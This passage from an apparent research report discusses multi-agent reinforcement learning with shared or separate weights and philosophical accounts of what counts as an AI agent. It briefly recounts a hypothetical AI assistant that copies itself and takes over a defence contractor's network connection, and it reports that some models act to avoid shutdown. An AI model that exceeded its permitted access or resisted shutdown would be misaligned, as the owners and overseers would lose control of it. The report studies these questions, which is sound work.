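In the shared Voting run at 1.7 billion parameters, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and a voter wrote 2,241. The aggregator made a quarter of the calls but supplied 76–90% of the gradient, measured by the norm of each role's contribution. The program averaged each output's loss over its own tokens. If every output had the same total push before averaging, as the toy example assumes, the aggregator's share would be 82%. On code, where the two roles' outputs were about equally long, the same assumption predicts 26%, and the measured share was 15–33%. For the four-billion-parameter model on mathematics,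 it predicts 67%, but the measured share was 91–96%, so output length doesn't fully explain the aggregator's share. WideSeek-R1 also averages each output's loss over its own tokens, and dividing by the number of copies doesn't correct for the length of their outputs.

The published figures also imply that the voters' and aggregator's gradients were almost at right angles in this run, with a cosine between about −0.02 and 0. The voters therefore seem to have learned slowly because the aggregator's gradient made up most of each update, rather than because it opposed theirs. Even so, the shared adapter moved farther per training step than any of the separate ones in 17 of the 18 pairs of runs. With separate adapters, the aggregator's gradient was just as dominant, but it changed only the aggregator.

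Zeng and colleagues then multiplied each output's loss by the average length for its role. The shared policy reached 90% of the improvement common to the runs at step 136, compared with step 281 before the change. Its accuracy peaked at 49.2%, close to the 50.9% with separate adapters. Early in training, the change closed 56% of the gap between the shared policy's voters and separately trained voters, so loss weighting explains much of the shared voters' slow start, but perhaps not all of it.

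The improvement didn't last. By step 300, the reweighted policy had fallen to 34.7%, only a few points above the untrained workflow, while the original shared policy was at 46.5% and reached 48.6% at step 400. Reweighting mainly sped up training, and it also introduced the same kind of decline that Zeng and colleagues had already seen with separate adapters.

### Why separate policies declined

With separate adapters, Voting fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300. The four-billion-parameter version fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. The voters' outputs became more random and hit the length limit more often. Fewer problems had at least one voter with the right answer.

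Zeng and colleagues attribute much of this to how the program divides its data. The three voters fill three batches in each training step, so their adapter gets three updates while the aggregator's gets one. When the researchers combined the voters' batches into a single update, accuracy kept rising to 60.9% at step 470 and was still 58.9% at step 500. This is one run, and they think the change delayed the decline rather than prevented it. The peak was ten points higher than in the original run, more than twice the gap between shared and separate adapters. Comparisons of shared and separate adapters can therefore partly reflect how often each set of weights is updated.

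The team reward did not cause the decline. When each voter's reward depended on its own answer, Voting peaked higher, at 56.0%, but then fell by 8.3 points. A single role trained without a workflow, but with the same three updates per step, fell by 7.4 points.

### Better teams with weaker solvers

In Voting and Orch-Workers, using the singly trained model in every role worked at least as well as training the whole workflow, at every size and on both tasks. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it raised Orch-Workers' accuracy on mathematics from 32.1% to 58.5%, although the model had never been trained in planning or synthesis. Better workers alone would also raise the score, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model improved at those two jobs. Transfer was uneven, and in Eval-Opt the same model did slightly worse than when it answered only once.

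Team training improved the workers' own answers, but less than training them alone would have. Near the peak of the Orch-Workers run with separate adapters, the workers were right 37% of the time, up from 26% before training, while a model trained alone for the same number of steps was right 50% of the time. The accuracy of the workflow as a whole rose from 34% to 56%, twice the workers' gain, partly because the synthesizer began to solve some problems that all three workers had got wrong.

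The team reward is one reason team training does worse. Across the Orch-Workers runs on mathematics, more than a third of the worker outputs that earned a reward were wrong. But voters rewarded for their own answers still trailed a singly trained model late in training, so better credit assignment alone wouldn't close the gap. Some of the gap may also come from the update schedule. The Voting run with merged updates reached 60.9%, well above the singly trained model's 50.2% in the same workflow, though it trained for longer.

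### A strategy that takes two roles

Eval-Opt with separate adapters was the exception, outperforming the singly trained model run in the same workflow at every size on mathematics and at the two smaller sizes on code. On mathematics, the generator had learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right. At 1.7 billion parameters, 58% of first attempts hit the 5,120-token limit, but 89% of those that finished were right. The evaluator sent back nearly all the unfinished attempts, and the generator completed many of them on a later turn.

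Neither habit helps much without the other. Training improved the pair but left the generator's first attempts less accurate than those of a model trained alone. When the workflow always accepted the first attempt, accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 49.9% for the model trained alone. The gap was larger with four billion parameters. The generator's first attempts were right 40.0% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the model trained alone, but the full workflow reached 75.2%.

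Much of this joint strategy worked around the length limit. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter generator, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished attempt scored 60.4% without an evaluator, and the singly trained model scored 57.4% when the researchers doubled its length limit. With 0.6 billion parameters, the evaluator contributed more, but often by solving the problem itself. Near the peak, Eval-Opt recovered from a wrong first attempt on 408 problems, and on 344 of them the right answer appeared in the evaluator's output before the generator's.

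The shared adapter also learned to complete unfinished attempts. At 1.7 billion parameters, retries eventually added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 21 for separate adapters at their peak. A joint strategy can therefore develop without separate weights, although it developed more slowly in these runs.

### When sharing wins

Other experiments are less consistent about whether shared or separate policies do better. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AT-GRPO, an algorithm that gives each role the team's reward plus a reward for its own job. It compares outputs only if they come from the same role at the same turn and respond to the same prompt. With models of 1.7 billion parameters, a coder and a tester scored 24.0% on the coding test LiveCodeBench when they had separate policies and 20.9% when they shared one. On the mathematics test OlympiadBench, the shared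 policy scored higher, 39.6% to 35.2%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharing a policy helps when roles need similar skills. In their mathematics workflow, one agent reasons directly and the other uses code, which also takes reasoning. The results for the eight-billion-parameter model support this less well. Shared and separate policies tied on OlympiadBench, and separate policies led by about five and seven points on two other mathematics tests.

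Another test shows how specialized roles can become. Zhao and colleagues trained two agents with separate weights to plan paths across a grid together, and the pair succeeded 96% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two agents' policies, success fell to 6%. Agents trained apart and then combined succeeded 16% of the time. Because the two agents shared no weights, the benefit of joint training must have come from practice with each other's outputs. A single shared policy also reached 96% on this task, so one set of weights can learn both roles.

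Roles that share weights also affect each other through their outputs. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained one model as both a searcher and a generator that answers from what the searcher finds. When the searcher's reward depended only on finding sufficient evidence, search improved faster than the generator's ability to use the results. The two roles improved more evenly when the reward also required the generator to accept the evidence as sufficient.

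*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem when GRPO uses the same average and standard deviation for all roles. Suppose a team makes five attempts at a question. Three answer directly and succeed, while two call a search agent, and one of those succeeds. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the search agent's outputs get advantages of +0.5 and −2. With the search agent's own average and standard deviation, they would get +1 and −1. In this example, sharing the statistics across roles more than doubles the search agent's mean squared advantage, which makes its updates noisier for reasons unrelated to the quality of its searches.

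Their remedy is to normalize each role's rewards separately, which can change whether shared or separate models score higher. In a search system with seven billion parameters per model, ordinary GRPO scored 41.5% with a shared model. It scored 28.0% with separate models, because they learned to stop calling the search agent. Normalizing by role raised the scores to 42.5% for the shared model and 43.8% for the separate ones. On mathematics, with the same normalization, separate models scored higher at four billion parameters and the shared model scored higher at eight billion. Zeng and colleagues already normalized rewards by role, so a lack of per-role normalization can't explain the gap they found.

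### Effects that no reward specifies

Four of the 1.7-billion-parameter Voting runs on mathematics used the same team reward. They differed only in which weights received each role's gradient, how the program weighted that gradient, or how many updates the program made. At step 300 their accuracies were 34.7%, 40.7%, 46.5% and 54.2%, so knowing the reward and which role received credit would not have been enough to predict them.

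Because the roles share weights, training in one role can change how the model behaves in the others. Predicting its behavior in one role therefore requires accounting for what it learned in the others.

Whether these side effects help or harm a role depends on the angle between gradients, the length of outputs and the size of batches. In the toy example, they even lower the reward that training is supposed to raise, so they don't amount to an additional goal of the weights. The experiments support treating the weights as a single object that training changes, which is a weaker claim than treating them as one that pursues an objective.

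## What formal definitions of an agent pick out

The weights that training changes are not necessarily the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which experiments can check. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

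### The mouse, the ice and the cheese

The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

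$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants the cheese therefore goes right, but so does a mouse that always goes right. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing *q* to 0.1 and letting the mouse learn about the change. This swaps the two chances, and only the mouse that wants the cheese switches to the left.

Kenton and colleagues represent this experiment as a graph. Its ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese in a single trial. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is *p*, the mechanism for getting the cheese is *q*, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes *p* or *q* while holding the other fixed, and draws an arrow from the changed mechanism to the decision rule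 if the rule changes in response. The new setting has to last for many trials so that the mouse can learn from it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has finished learning, would show only how the old rule performs in a new situation.

Further interventions separate goals from means. The mouse also adapts to the ice, since it should choose the opposite side if *p* falls below 0.5. But it would ignore the ice if its position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, so position is only a means. It would also ignore the cheese's location if its choice stopped affecting its position, which shows that the rule responds to the cheese because of what the choice brings about.

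### Training as the agent

Whether a trained network counts as an agent depends on whether the system being tested includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues compare the case to a thermostat. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it at the wrong times, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when it is considered together with its design process.

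Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The learned policy generally isn't one, because once training stops it no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do. In WideSeek-R1, for example, if the scoring program began to give short tables higher scores during training, the lead and subagents would come to behave differently, but the same change after training would leave the weights as they were.

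Language models complicate this verdict because they can change their behaviour while their weights stay fixed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original definition, note in *Agency from a causal perspective* that a language model can learn some things from its prompt. They treat adaptation as a matter of degree. It can take generations, as when a species grows thicker fur, or moments, as when a person puts on a coat. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. A lead agent may also change its plan when it learns from its prompt that the search tool now returns outdated pages.

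A model with fixed weights can, in principle, still learn from experience. A reinforcement learning algorithm is a rule for choosing the next action from a history of actions and rewards, and *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a language model this way, with the history in its context. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) construct networks with fixed weights that approximate several such algorithms over a limited number of steps. *Zeva* (2026) applies the idea to a robot, which records what it saw, what it did and what changed, then uses these records to guide its later actions.

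It is less clear whether existing models respond to consequences in this way. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) found that language models shift toward high-scoring examples when the prompt shows the scores. But *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, and the models improved almost as much when the rewards in their context were flipped, random or missing as when they were correct. Shuffled or corrupted records of past attempts helped as much as real ones. This improvement doesn't pass the test, since it hardly depends on what the actions achieved. However, the experiment only covered raw records of attempts and rewards, not plain statements that the world had changed.

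A model can change its behaviour suitably without qualifying as an agent. For example, a model that goes left whenever its prompt contains the word "left" will appear to follow the cheese. To qualify, it would also have to stop adjusting its behaviour once its context showed that its choice made no difference. An instance that meets this condition is an agent without any retraining, at least for the kinds of change it can detect from its context.

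### Own reward, team reward and frozen subagents

The test can also show whose interests a shared policy serves during training. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss copies that share weights, so the following application of their test is an original analysis. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, own-reward updates lead to defection and team-reward updates lead to cooperation. The experimenter now changes what cooperating does and trains the policy again.

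| Change to the game | Trained on own reward | Trained on team reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Defects | Cooperates |
| Cooperating earns the instance itself 3 more points | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Cooperating earns its partner 3 more points | Defects | Cooperates |
| Cooperating costs the instance itself 4 more points | Defects | Defects |
| Cooperating costs its partner 4 more points | Defects | Defects |

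The policy trained on each instance's own reward will cooperate for a bonus of 3, but only if the bonus goes to the instance that earned it. A bonus for the partner won't make it cooperate, however large. The policy trained on the team's reward adapts to the total, so a penalty of 4 makes it defect whichever instance receives the penalty. The instances share weights in both cases, but the two policies adapt to different consequences.

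When the subagents are frozen, as in Moonshot's system, only the orchestrator's behaviour adapts, and it adjusts to the subagents' habits as the mouse adjusts to the ice. The orchestrator responds to how its actions affect the final result, so the decisions belong to one instance, although the whole team produces the outcome. If the system also included the earlier training that produced the subagents, whether they count as agents would change, as it does for the thermostat when its designers are included.

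A shared reward also raises the question of whether the team counts as one agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns decisions to agents according to the rewards they respond to, so it would treat all the instances of a team-reward system as a single agent. It also treats a human and a robot assistant with a common goal as a single agent, but Kenton and colleagues regard that result as an error caused by breaking one of the procedure's assumptions. The procedure is therefore only weak evidence that the team is one agent.

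Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use a stricter standard, under which a group is a collective agent if a simpler model that treats the group as one rational agent correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels, and changed the citizens' preferences. Modelling countries as agents gave 89% less error than assuming that nothing would change when each country adopted its median vote, but 9% more error when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

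By this standard, sharing a reward isn't enough. In another of their examples, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a reward of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, but two players who each respond best to the other can also settle on 0. Training a shared policy on the team's reward can also fail to reach the single agent's choice, depending on the initial weights. If *p* is the policy's probability of choosing 1, the expected reward is (1 − *p*)² + 2*p*², whose slope is 6*p* − 2. Training therefore leads both players to choose 1 if *p* starts above one third, and 0 if it starts below.

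### Two instances with one decision rule

The intervention test requires the experimenter to change one mechanism while holding the rest fixed. This is impossible for the decision rules of two instances that share weights, because any change to the weights can alter both rules, even if labels let the instances behave differently. Kenton and colleagues give every decision its own mechanism in their graphs, and they advise against using variables whose values can rule each other out. Two decision rules that come from one set of weights are such variables.

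*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) provides a better way to diagram the situation. One decision rule can have arrows to several decisions, and each arrow stands for a separate random draw. Whether the draws are separate or shared affects what a policy can achieve. In the paper's version of the absentminded driver, leaving at the first exit scores 0, leaving at the second scores 4, and driving on scores 1. A driver who draws afresh at each exit and leaves with probability 1/3 averages 4/3. A driver who uses a single draw for both exits can't average more than 1, because both decisions are then the same.

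Drawing one decision rule instead of two gives the wrong prediction for own-reward training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this model treats the shared rule as a single decision that aims to maximize one instance's payoff. Because the partner's behaviour changes with the rule, that payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², where *p* is the probability of cooperating. The payoff rises from 1 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so the rule should learn to cooperate. Own-reward training teaches it to defect instead, which doesn't maximize the payoff of either instance or of the pair. A model with two players, each adjusting its own rule in response to the other's, predicts this outcome correctly, so the best model of own-reward training has two decision rules even though the system has only one.

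This mismatch largely disappears with a team reward, because one rule and one total describe the training well unless it gets stuck at a poor local peak. An experimenter could also separate the instances by copying the weights and training one copy while the other stays fixed. This makes the test possible, but on a different system, in which changing one instance no longer changes the other. Only the design with frozen subagents already meets the requirement, because its orchestrator and subagents run on separate weights.

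### Agency relative to a frame

These verdicts all depend on how somebody models the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is true of agency in general. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a prior choice before judging whether a system has any one of these properties, and that these choices together make up a reference frame.

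In one of Abel and colleagues' examples of the boundary, a stick that someone is holding may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could enclose its random number generator and every layer of its neural network, or only the last few layers. Citing earlier work, they add that moving the boundary can change which policy is best.

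Whether a system originates its own actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, a point that Abel and colleagues take from Kenton and colleagues. In the original example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if it leaves out the readings.

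Goals are just as hard to pin down from behaviour. If a broken thermostat always sets a room to 20 degrees, its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing so, and any behaviour is optimal for a system that gets zero reward whatever it does. Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The same ambiguity underlies the disagreement about frozen language models, because an observer can treat the context either as an input to an unchanging rule or as experience that gives the instance a new rule for its next action.

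Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that an observer has to choose a frame, not that every frame is equally good. Once the observer has fixed the variables, the results of interventions are matters of fact. The policy trained on its own reward keeps defecting when cooperation becomes better for its partner, regardless of who draws the graph. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to choose between frames, but they leave the question open.

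The same system can also be correctly described as one agent or two, depending on the level of detail. In actor–critic learning, an actor picks the actions that a critic rates highly, while the critic learns to predict the reward. A detailed model shows two agents, neither of which has the reward as its goal. A coarser model leaves out the critic and shows one agent that maximizes the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved for a one-step case that the coarse model correctly predicts the effects of every intervention it can represent.

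*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes a competing approach and looks for agency inside the system. It warns of an infinite regress if an outside agent has to draw the system's boundary, which a system could avoid by determining its own. Copies that share weights determine their own boundaries only to a small extent. An orchestrator may decide how many subagents to launch, but the developers decide what each can see and which actions the training update credits.

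### Scoring goals instead of finding agents

Some researchers try to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal instead of deciding whether it is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a possible goal and finds the most random policy that reaches each achievable level of success. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's behaviour than a uniform guess does. A mouse choosing between two sides scores one bit if it always goes to the side more likely to have cheese, about 0.53 bits if it goes there 90% of the time, and zero if it picks a side by coin toss.

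Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticize this approach in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If the maze has no cheese, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, all strategies are equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing a goal. They acknowledge that a result in the original paper may cover some of these cases. An intervention test works better for the empty maze because the experimenter can put cheese in it.

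Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry. The same question arises for an instance in a team with a common reward, which might be pursuing the team's score or its own.

Adding a second mouse creates another difficulty, because each mouse's best choice may depend on the other's. The modeller has to assume that they cooperate or compete and then solve for an equilibrium, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows. Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying a network's task. This is weak evidence about large models, where researchers can examine much more than raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody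 can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

The two taxis that share a policy are another awkward case. When their inputs are identical, the best they can do for the team is to each toss a coin. Because its choice is then completely random, each taxi scores zero for the goal that training has optimized as far as a shared policy allows.

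### Does the credited unit set the boundary?

If agency needs a frame, training might supply one. An observer could draw the agent's boundary around all the actions that the update credits with the same reward. (This proposal, like the analysis of shared weights above, is original to this report.) Own-reward training would then put a boundary around each instance, team-reward training would put one around the whole team, and training with frozen subagents would put one around the orchestrator. Anyone can read this boundary from the training code, regardless of their purpose. It also agrees with the Prisoner's Dilemma interventions, in which the policy adapted to one instance's payoff or to the pair's.

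The boundary isn't always sharp. If two players share rewards as in OpenAI Five's team spirit, with a weight of 0.6 on the team average, each action gets 0.7 of its own instance's reward and 0.3 of its partner's. The boundary can also leave out influences that shape a system. In the experiment with population-based training, learners often came to cooperate even though their own updates credited each action only with the current round's reward. Evolution strategies don't credit individual actions at all.

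A more serious problem is that developers can train one set of weights under several credit schemes in turn. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, switch between updates for solving, delegating and writing rubrics, each with its own reward. If the way credit is assigned determines an agent's boundary, that boundary moves every few updates. The weights also contain no record of which scheme produced which part of their behaviour.

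In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this history can disappear completely from the policy's weight. The single-weight policy starts at θ = 0, where it cooperates half the time. One own-reward step with a step size of 1 lowers θ to −0.75, and one team-reward step of the same size then raises it to about 0.28, where the policy cooperates 57% of the time. A single team-reward step with a step size of 0.28, also starting from θ = 0, produces the same weight. The two policies are identical and will behave the same way in every future game, but under the proposal one has a mixed history of boundaries and the other has a boundary around the team. If small steps of the two kinds keep alternating, the policy settles at cooperating two thirds of the time, which neither scheme would produce alone.

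A defender of the proposal could draw the boundary around a period of training instead of around the weights. This fits the view of Kenton and colleagues that the training process is the agent. Each period then has its own agent, and the same weights can serve several agents in succession without contradiction. But this boundary applies only to training, so it no longer determines what an instance pursues when it runs on finished weights.

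To learn which consequences a subagent's behaviour depends on, somebody would have to test that instance. They could tell it in some prompts that a confident guess would please whoever grades its report but spoil the team's table, and in others that admitting failure would lower its grade but save the table. They could then vary the size of each effect, sometimes removing it, and see how the subagent's behaviour changes.

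## Arguments for counting the instance, the team or the weights

Testing a subagent in this way can show which consequences its behaviour depends on, but it assumes that the subagent is the right thing to test. An experimenter could also test the whole team, or every copy that runs on the same weights. Philosophers call the choice between such candidates the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define it as the problem of saying which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that even someone who treats talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction has to decide what those beliefs belong to.

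### The instance

The argument for counting instances is that an agent is whatever takes in information, keeps it, and uses it to choose its next action. In a system like WideSeek-R1, each instance does this separately. A web page that a subagent opens enters only that subagent's context, and the weights don't change during the episode. Each instance generates the tokens that make up its actions from its own context. By this definition, a lead with ten subagents is eleven agents.

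The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that chatbot users talk to a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are roughly states that work like beliefs and desires, whether or not the system has a mind. He takes the quasi-agent to be a virtual entity that belongs to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate because successive replies may come from data centres in different states, and one chip can serve many conversations at once. Chalmers compares the virtual entity to the shopping cart on a retailer's website. Many machines may store and display the cart, but the shopper deals with one cart throughout the visit.

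A thread can also continue after its model is replaced, since some services pass a conversation from one model to another partway through, for example when a question needs more reasoning. On Chalmers's view, the user is still talking to the same entity. Beckmann and Butlin think a new one has taken over, because of how language models keep track of a conversation. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that it uses to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction that follows 100 tokens draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

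Some of this stored information isn't in the transcript. Researchers found that when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and steered the wording toward that ending. A different model that took over halfway through the line would receive the words but couldn't use the stored vectors. It would have to read the transcript itself and might plan another ending.

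By the same reasoning, the members of a team count separately. A subagent's report reaches the lead as text, without the vectors that the subagent stored while researching. Even when both run on the same weights, the lead has to build its own representation of the report, much as a different model would.

One objection to counting instances is that they are too brief and disconnected to be agents. A WideSeek-R1 subagent lasts at most 20 turns. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that even within one conversation, the steps are separate computations connected by little besides the transcript. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) add that a model keeps no record between calls unless somebody supplies the earlier text. If a user makes two calls meant for the same agent, an observer may be unable to tell whether the same agent answered both.

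Beckmann and Butlin tested how much the stored vectors matter. They had the model Qwen 3 32B process a long conversation in which it gradually took on the character of a conscious being. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. After they shifted the vectors stored from its own earlier replies by about 15% toward the ordinary assistant character, leaving the words unchanged, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. This is a preliminary experiment on one model, but it shows that the transcript isn't the only thing connecting the steps.

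The short life of an instance seems a weak objection to counting it, since in 20 turns a subagent can make a plan, notice that the plan has failed and try another. A stronger objection is that training doesn't change any instance. A defender can say that training determines what future instances will be like, just as breeding changes future dogs without changing any living one. But thousands of instances then behave alike, and the explanation has to mention the weights because nothing inside a single instance accounts for the similarity.

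### The team

The argument for counting the team defines an agent as whatever pursues a goal and adjusts its actions to reach it. By that definition, the team in WideSeek-R1 is the agent, because the goal is an accurate table and no member can produce one alone. The lead has no search tool, and the subagents never see the original question. Training also rewarded every member's actions according to the table's quality.

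Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give this way of counting a practical purpose in *How to Count AIs*. In their opening example, set in 2030, an AI assistant offers to improve a household's slow internet connection and makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' systems. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one AI agent or eighteen.

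The choice between counting the instance, the team or the weights matters for legal liability. Arbel and colleagues argue that tracing each action to a human owner won't be enough, because owners can't supervise every decision their systems make. They argue that the law will also need to create incentives for AI agents themselves, for example by seizing assets the agents need. A penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's own goals.

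They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will deter them. The law should then treat them as one agent.

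We can count the seventeen copies in the same way. If each copy cares only about the speed of the connection, deleting one doesn't deter the others, because they can finish the job. If each cares about doing well at its own part of the work, a penalty on one gives the others no reason to change. The copies share weights in both cases, so sharing weights doesn't settle how many agents there are. By the same reasoning, systems from different companies could form one agent if they had the same goal.

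Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, rather than trying to work out the goals of every swarm. Humans would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. The systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, since they could lose money and computing power if they chose badly. A-corps that made such mistakes would tend to go bankrupt, and those that survived would behave like single agents. This depends on AI managers being able to identify other systems' goals, which human developers still find difficult. The proposal also allows lower-level systems inside an A-corp to have their own goals. It would therefore give people a stable entity to sue without settling how many agents are inside.

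Another argument for a larger unit comes from engineering. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that any reported result belongs to a configured system

$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

where *M* is the model and *H* is the harness, meaning the software that manages its memory, tools and permissions. *E* is the environment, and *U* is the person or institution that delegated the task. They cite research on coding agents in which a better interface improved results without any change to the weights. If the same weights succeed with one harness and fail with another, a measured ability can't belong to the weights alone.

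This is a good rule for interpreting test results but a weaker definition of an agent. Zhu and Cai describe agency as a property of the whole configuration, including the environment, which leaves it unclear what the agent is acting on. Treating the whole configuration as the agent also weakens the claim that teams can do what their members can't. WideSeek-R1's lead agent can't search because its designers gave it no search tool. With one, the same base model could fill in tables alone, though less accurately. Zhu and Cai also note that comparisons using equal amounts of computation raise doubts about whether some reported gains come from teamwork or just more computation.

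The usual objections to counting the team are that it dissolves when the episode ends and that its members may have opposed rewards, as in self-play. Instances also end with the episode, so the first objection gives no reason to count them instead. A team can last longer than its members if an orchestrator keeps replacing its subagents during a long project. Opposed rewards are a more serious problem because the two players then have no common goal.

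A defender can accept this and count a group as an agent only when its members share a goal. Self-play then involves two agents, and a cooperative research team involves one. But this makes the count depend on what the instances are trying to do, and a shared reward during training doesn't guarantee a shared goal afterwards. A group with a common reward can also fail to act as a single rational agent would, as the two-player examples in the discussion of formal definitions showed.

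### The weights

The weights outlast every instance and team, and they carry over what the system learned in earlier episodes. Instances that never communicate behave alike because they share weights. A developer who wants to change how all future copies behave has to retrain or replace the weights, since correcting one instance affects only one conversation. If an agent is whatever learns from experience and keeps its habits over time, then of the three candidates, only the weights do so across episodes.

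Some discussions of AI welfare treat the weights as the subject. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes a "Base Model View", on which a language model's welfare belongs to the underlying model. It also considers the alternative that each conversation has its own welfare subject. Birch has discussed a related idea, the shoggoth hypothesis, that one lasting conscious subject is behind all the characters a model plays. Arbel and colleagues report that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models behave in ways that avoid shutdown. They add that this promise won't reassure a system whose goals belong to a single conversation or to a swarm.

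Evolutionary biology similarly distinguishes what lasts from what acts. The biologist Richard Dawkins called genes replicators, because they pass on their structure in copies, and animals' bodies vehicles, because they carry the genes and act as units. Natural selection changes which genes are common, but the animals do the hunting and hiding. Weights resemble replicators, since developers can copy them exactly and they survive the instances that run on them. The vehicle could be an instance or a team, just as biologists can treat either an ant or its colony as the unit that acts. Dawkins did not mean that genes literally want anything, so the comparison does not support the idea that weights do. It is also imperfect, because genes spread when their vehicles reproduce, whereas training edits the weights directly.

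The main objection to counting the weights is that they do nothing until somebody runs them. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, unlike an instance, and behaves very differently in different contexts. A defender can answer the first two points by counting the weights together with everything currently running on them. The running system exists in particular places, and its state changes as it works.

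If the weights count as a single agent, that agent would hold contradictory beliefs whenever one instance learns that an event happened and another learns that it didn't. Self-play makes the problem worse, since the same weights can play both attacker and defender. Training one role can also interfere with the other, as if two agents were competing for the same network.

Beckmann and Butlin offer a narrower version of the weights view that avoids some of these problems. They distinguish personas, which are stable characters with consistent values, from roles, which are more superficial. A model that plays Voldemort but still refuses harmful requests is in a role, and its persona is still the helpful assistant. On their "model-persona" view, one mind consists of all the running mechanisms that produce a particular persona, across all the conversations in which it appears. They compare this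 to a television character whose captors run many copies of his uploaded mind at once. Each copy has his skills and temperament but doesn't know about the others, and it seems natural to regard them all as him.

On this view, an attacker and a defender could be one assistant following two sets of instructions. That depends on how deeply training has changed each role, and the experiments measured only their behaviour. Contradictory beliefs also seem less strange if the mind has many branches with different experiences. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the lack of memory connecting the branches is a significant disadvantage of the view.

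Their proposal requires personas to be distinct enough to recognize again in a new conversation. In one study they cite, models answered questions in 275 different roles, and between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation in their internal activity, depending on the model. This shows that the variation has a simple structure, but not that it divides into separate characters. If developers trained away every persona except the assistant, their view would imply one mind per model, which is close to the original claim about the weights.

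### What was rewarded and what the system wants

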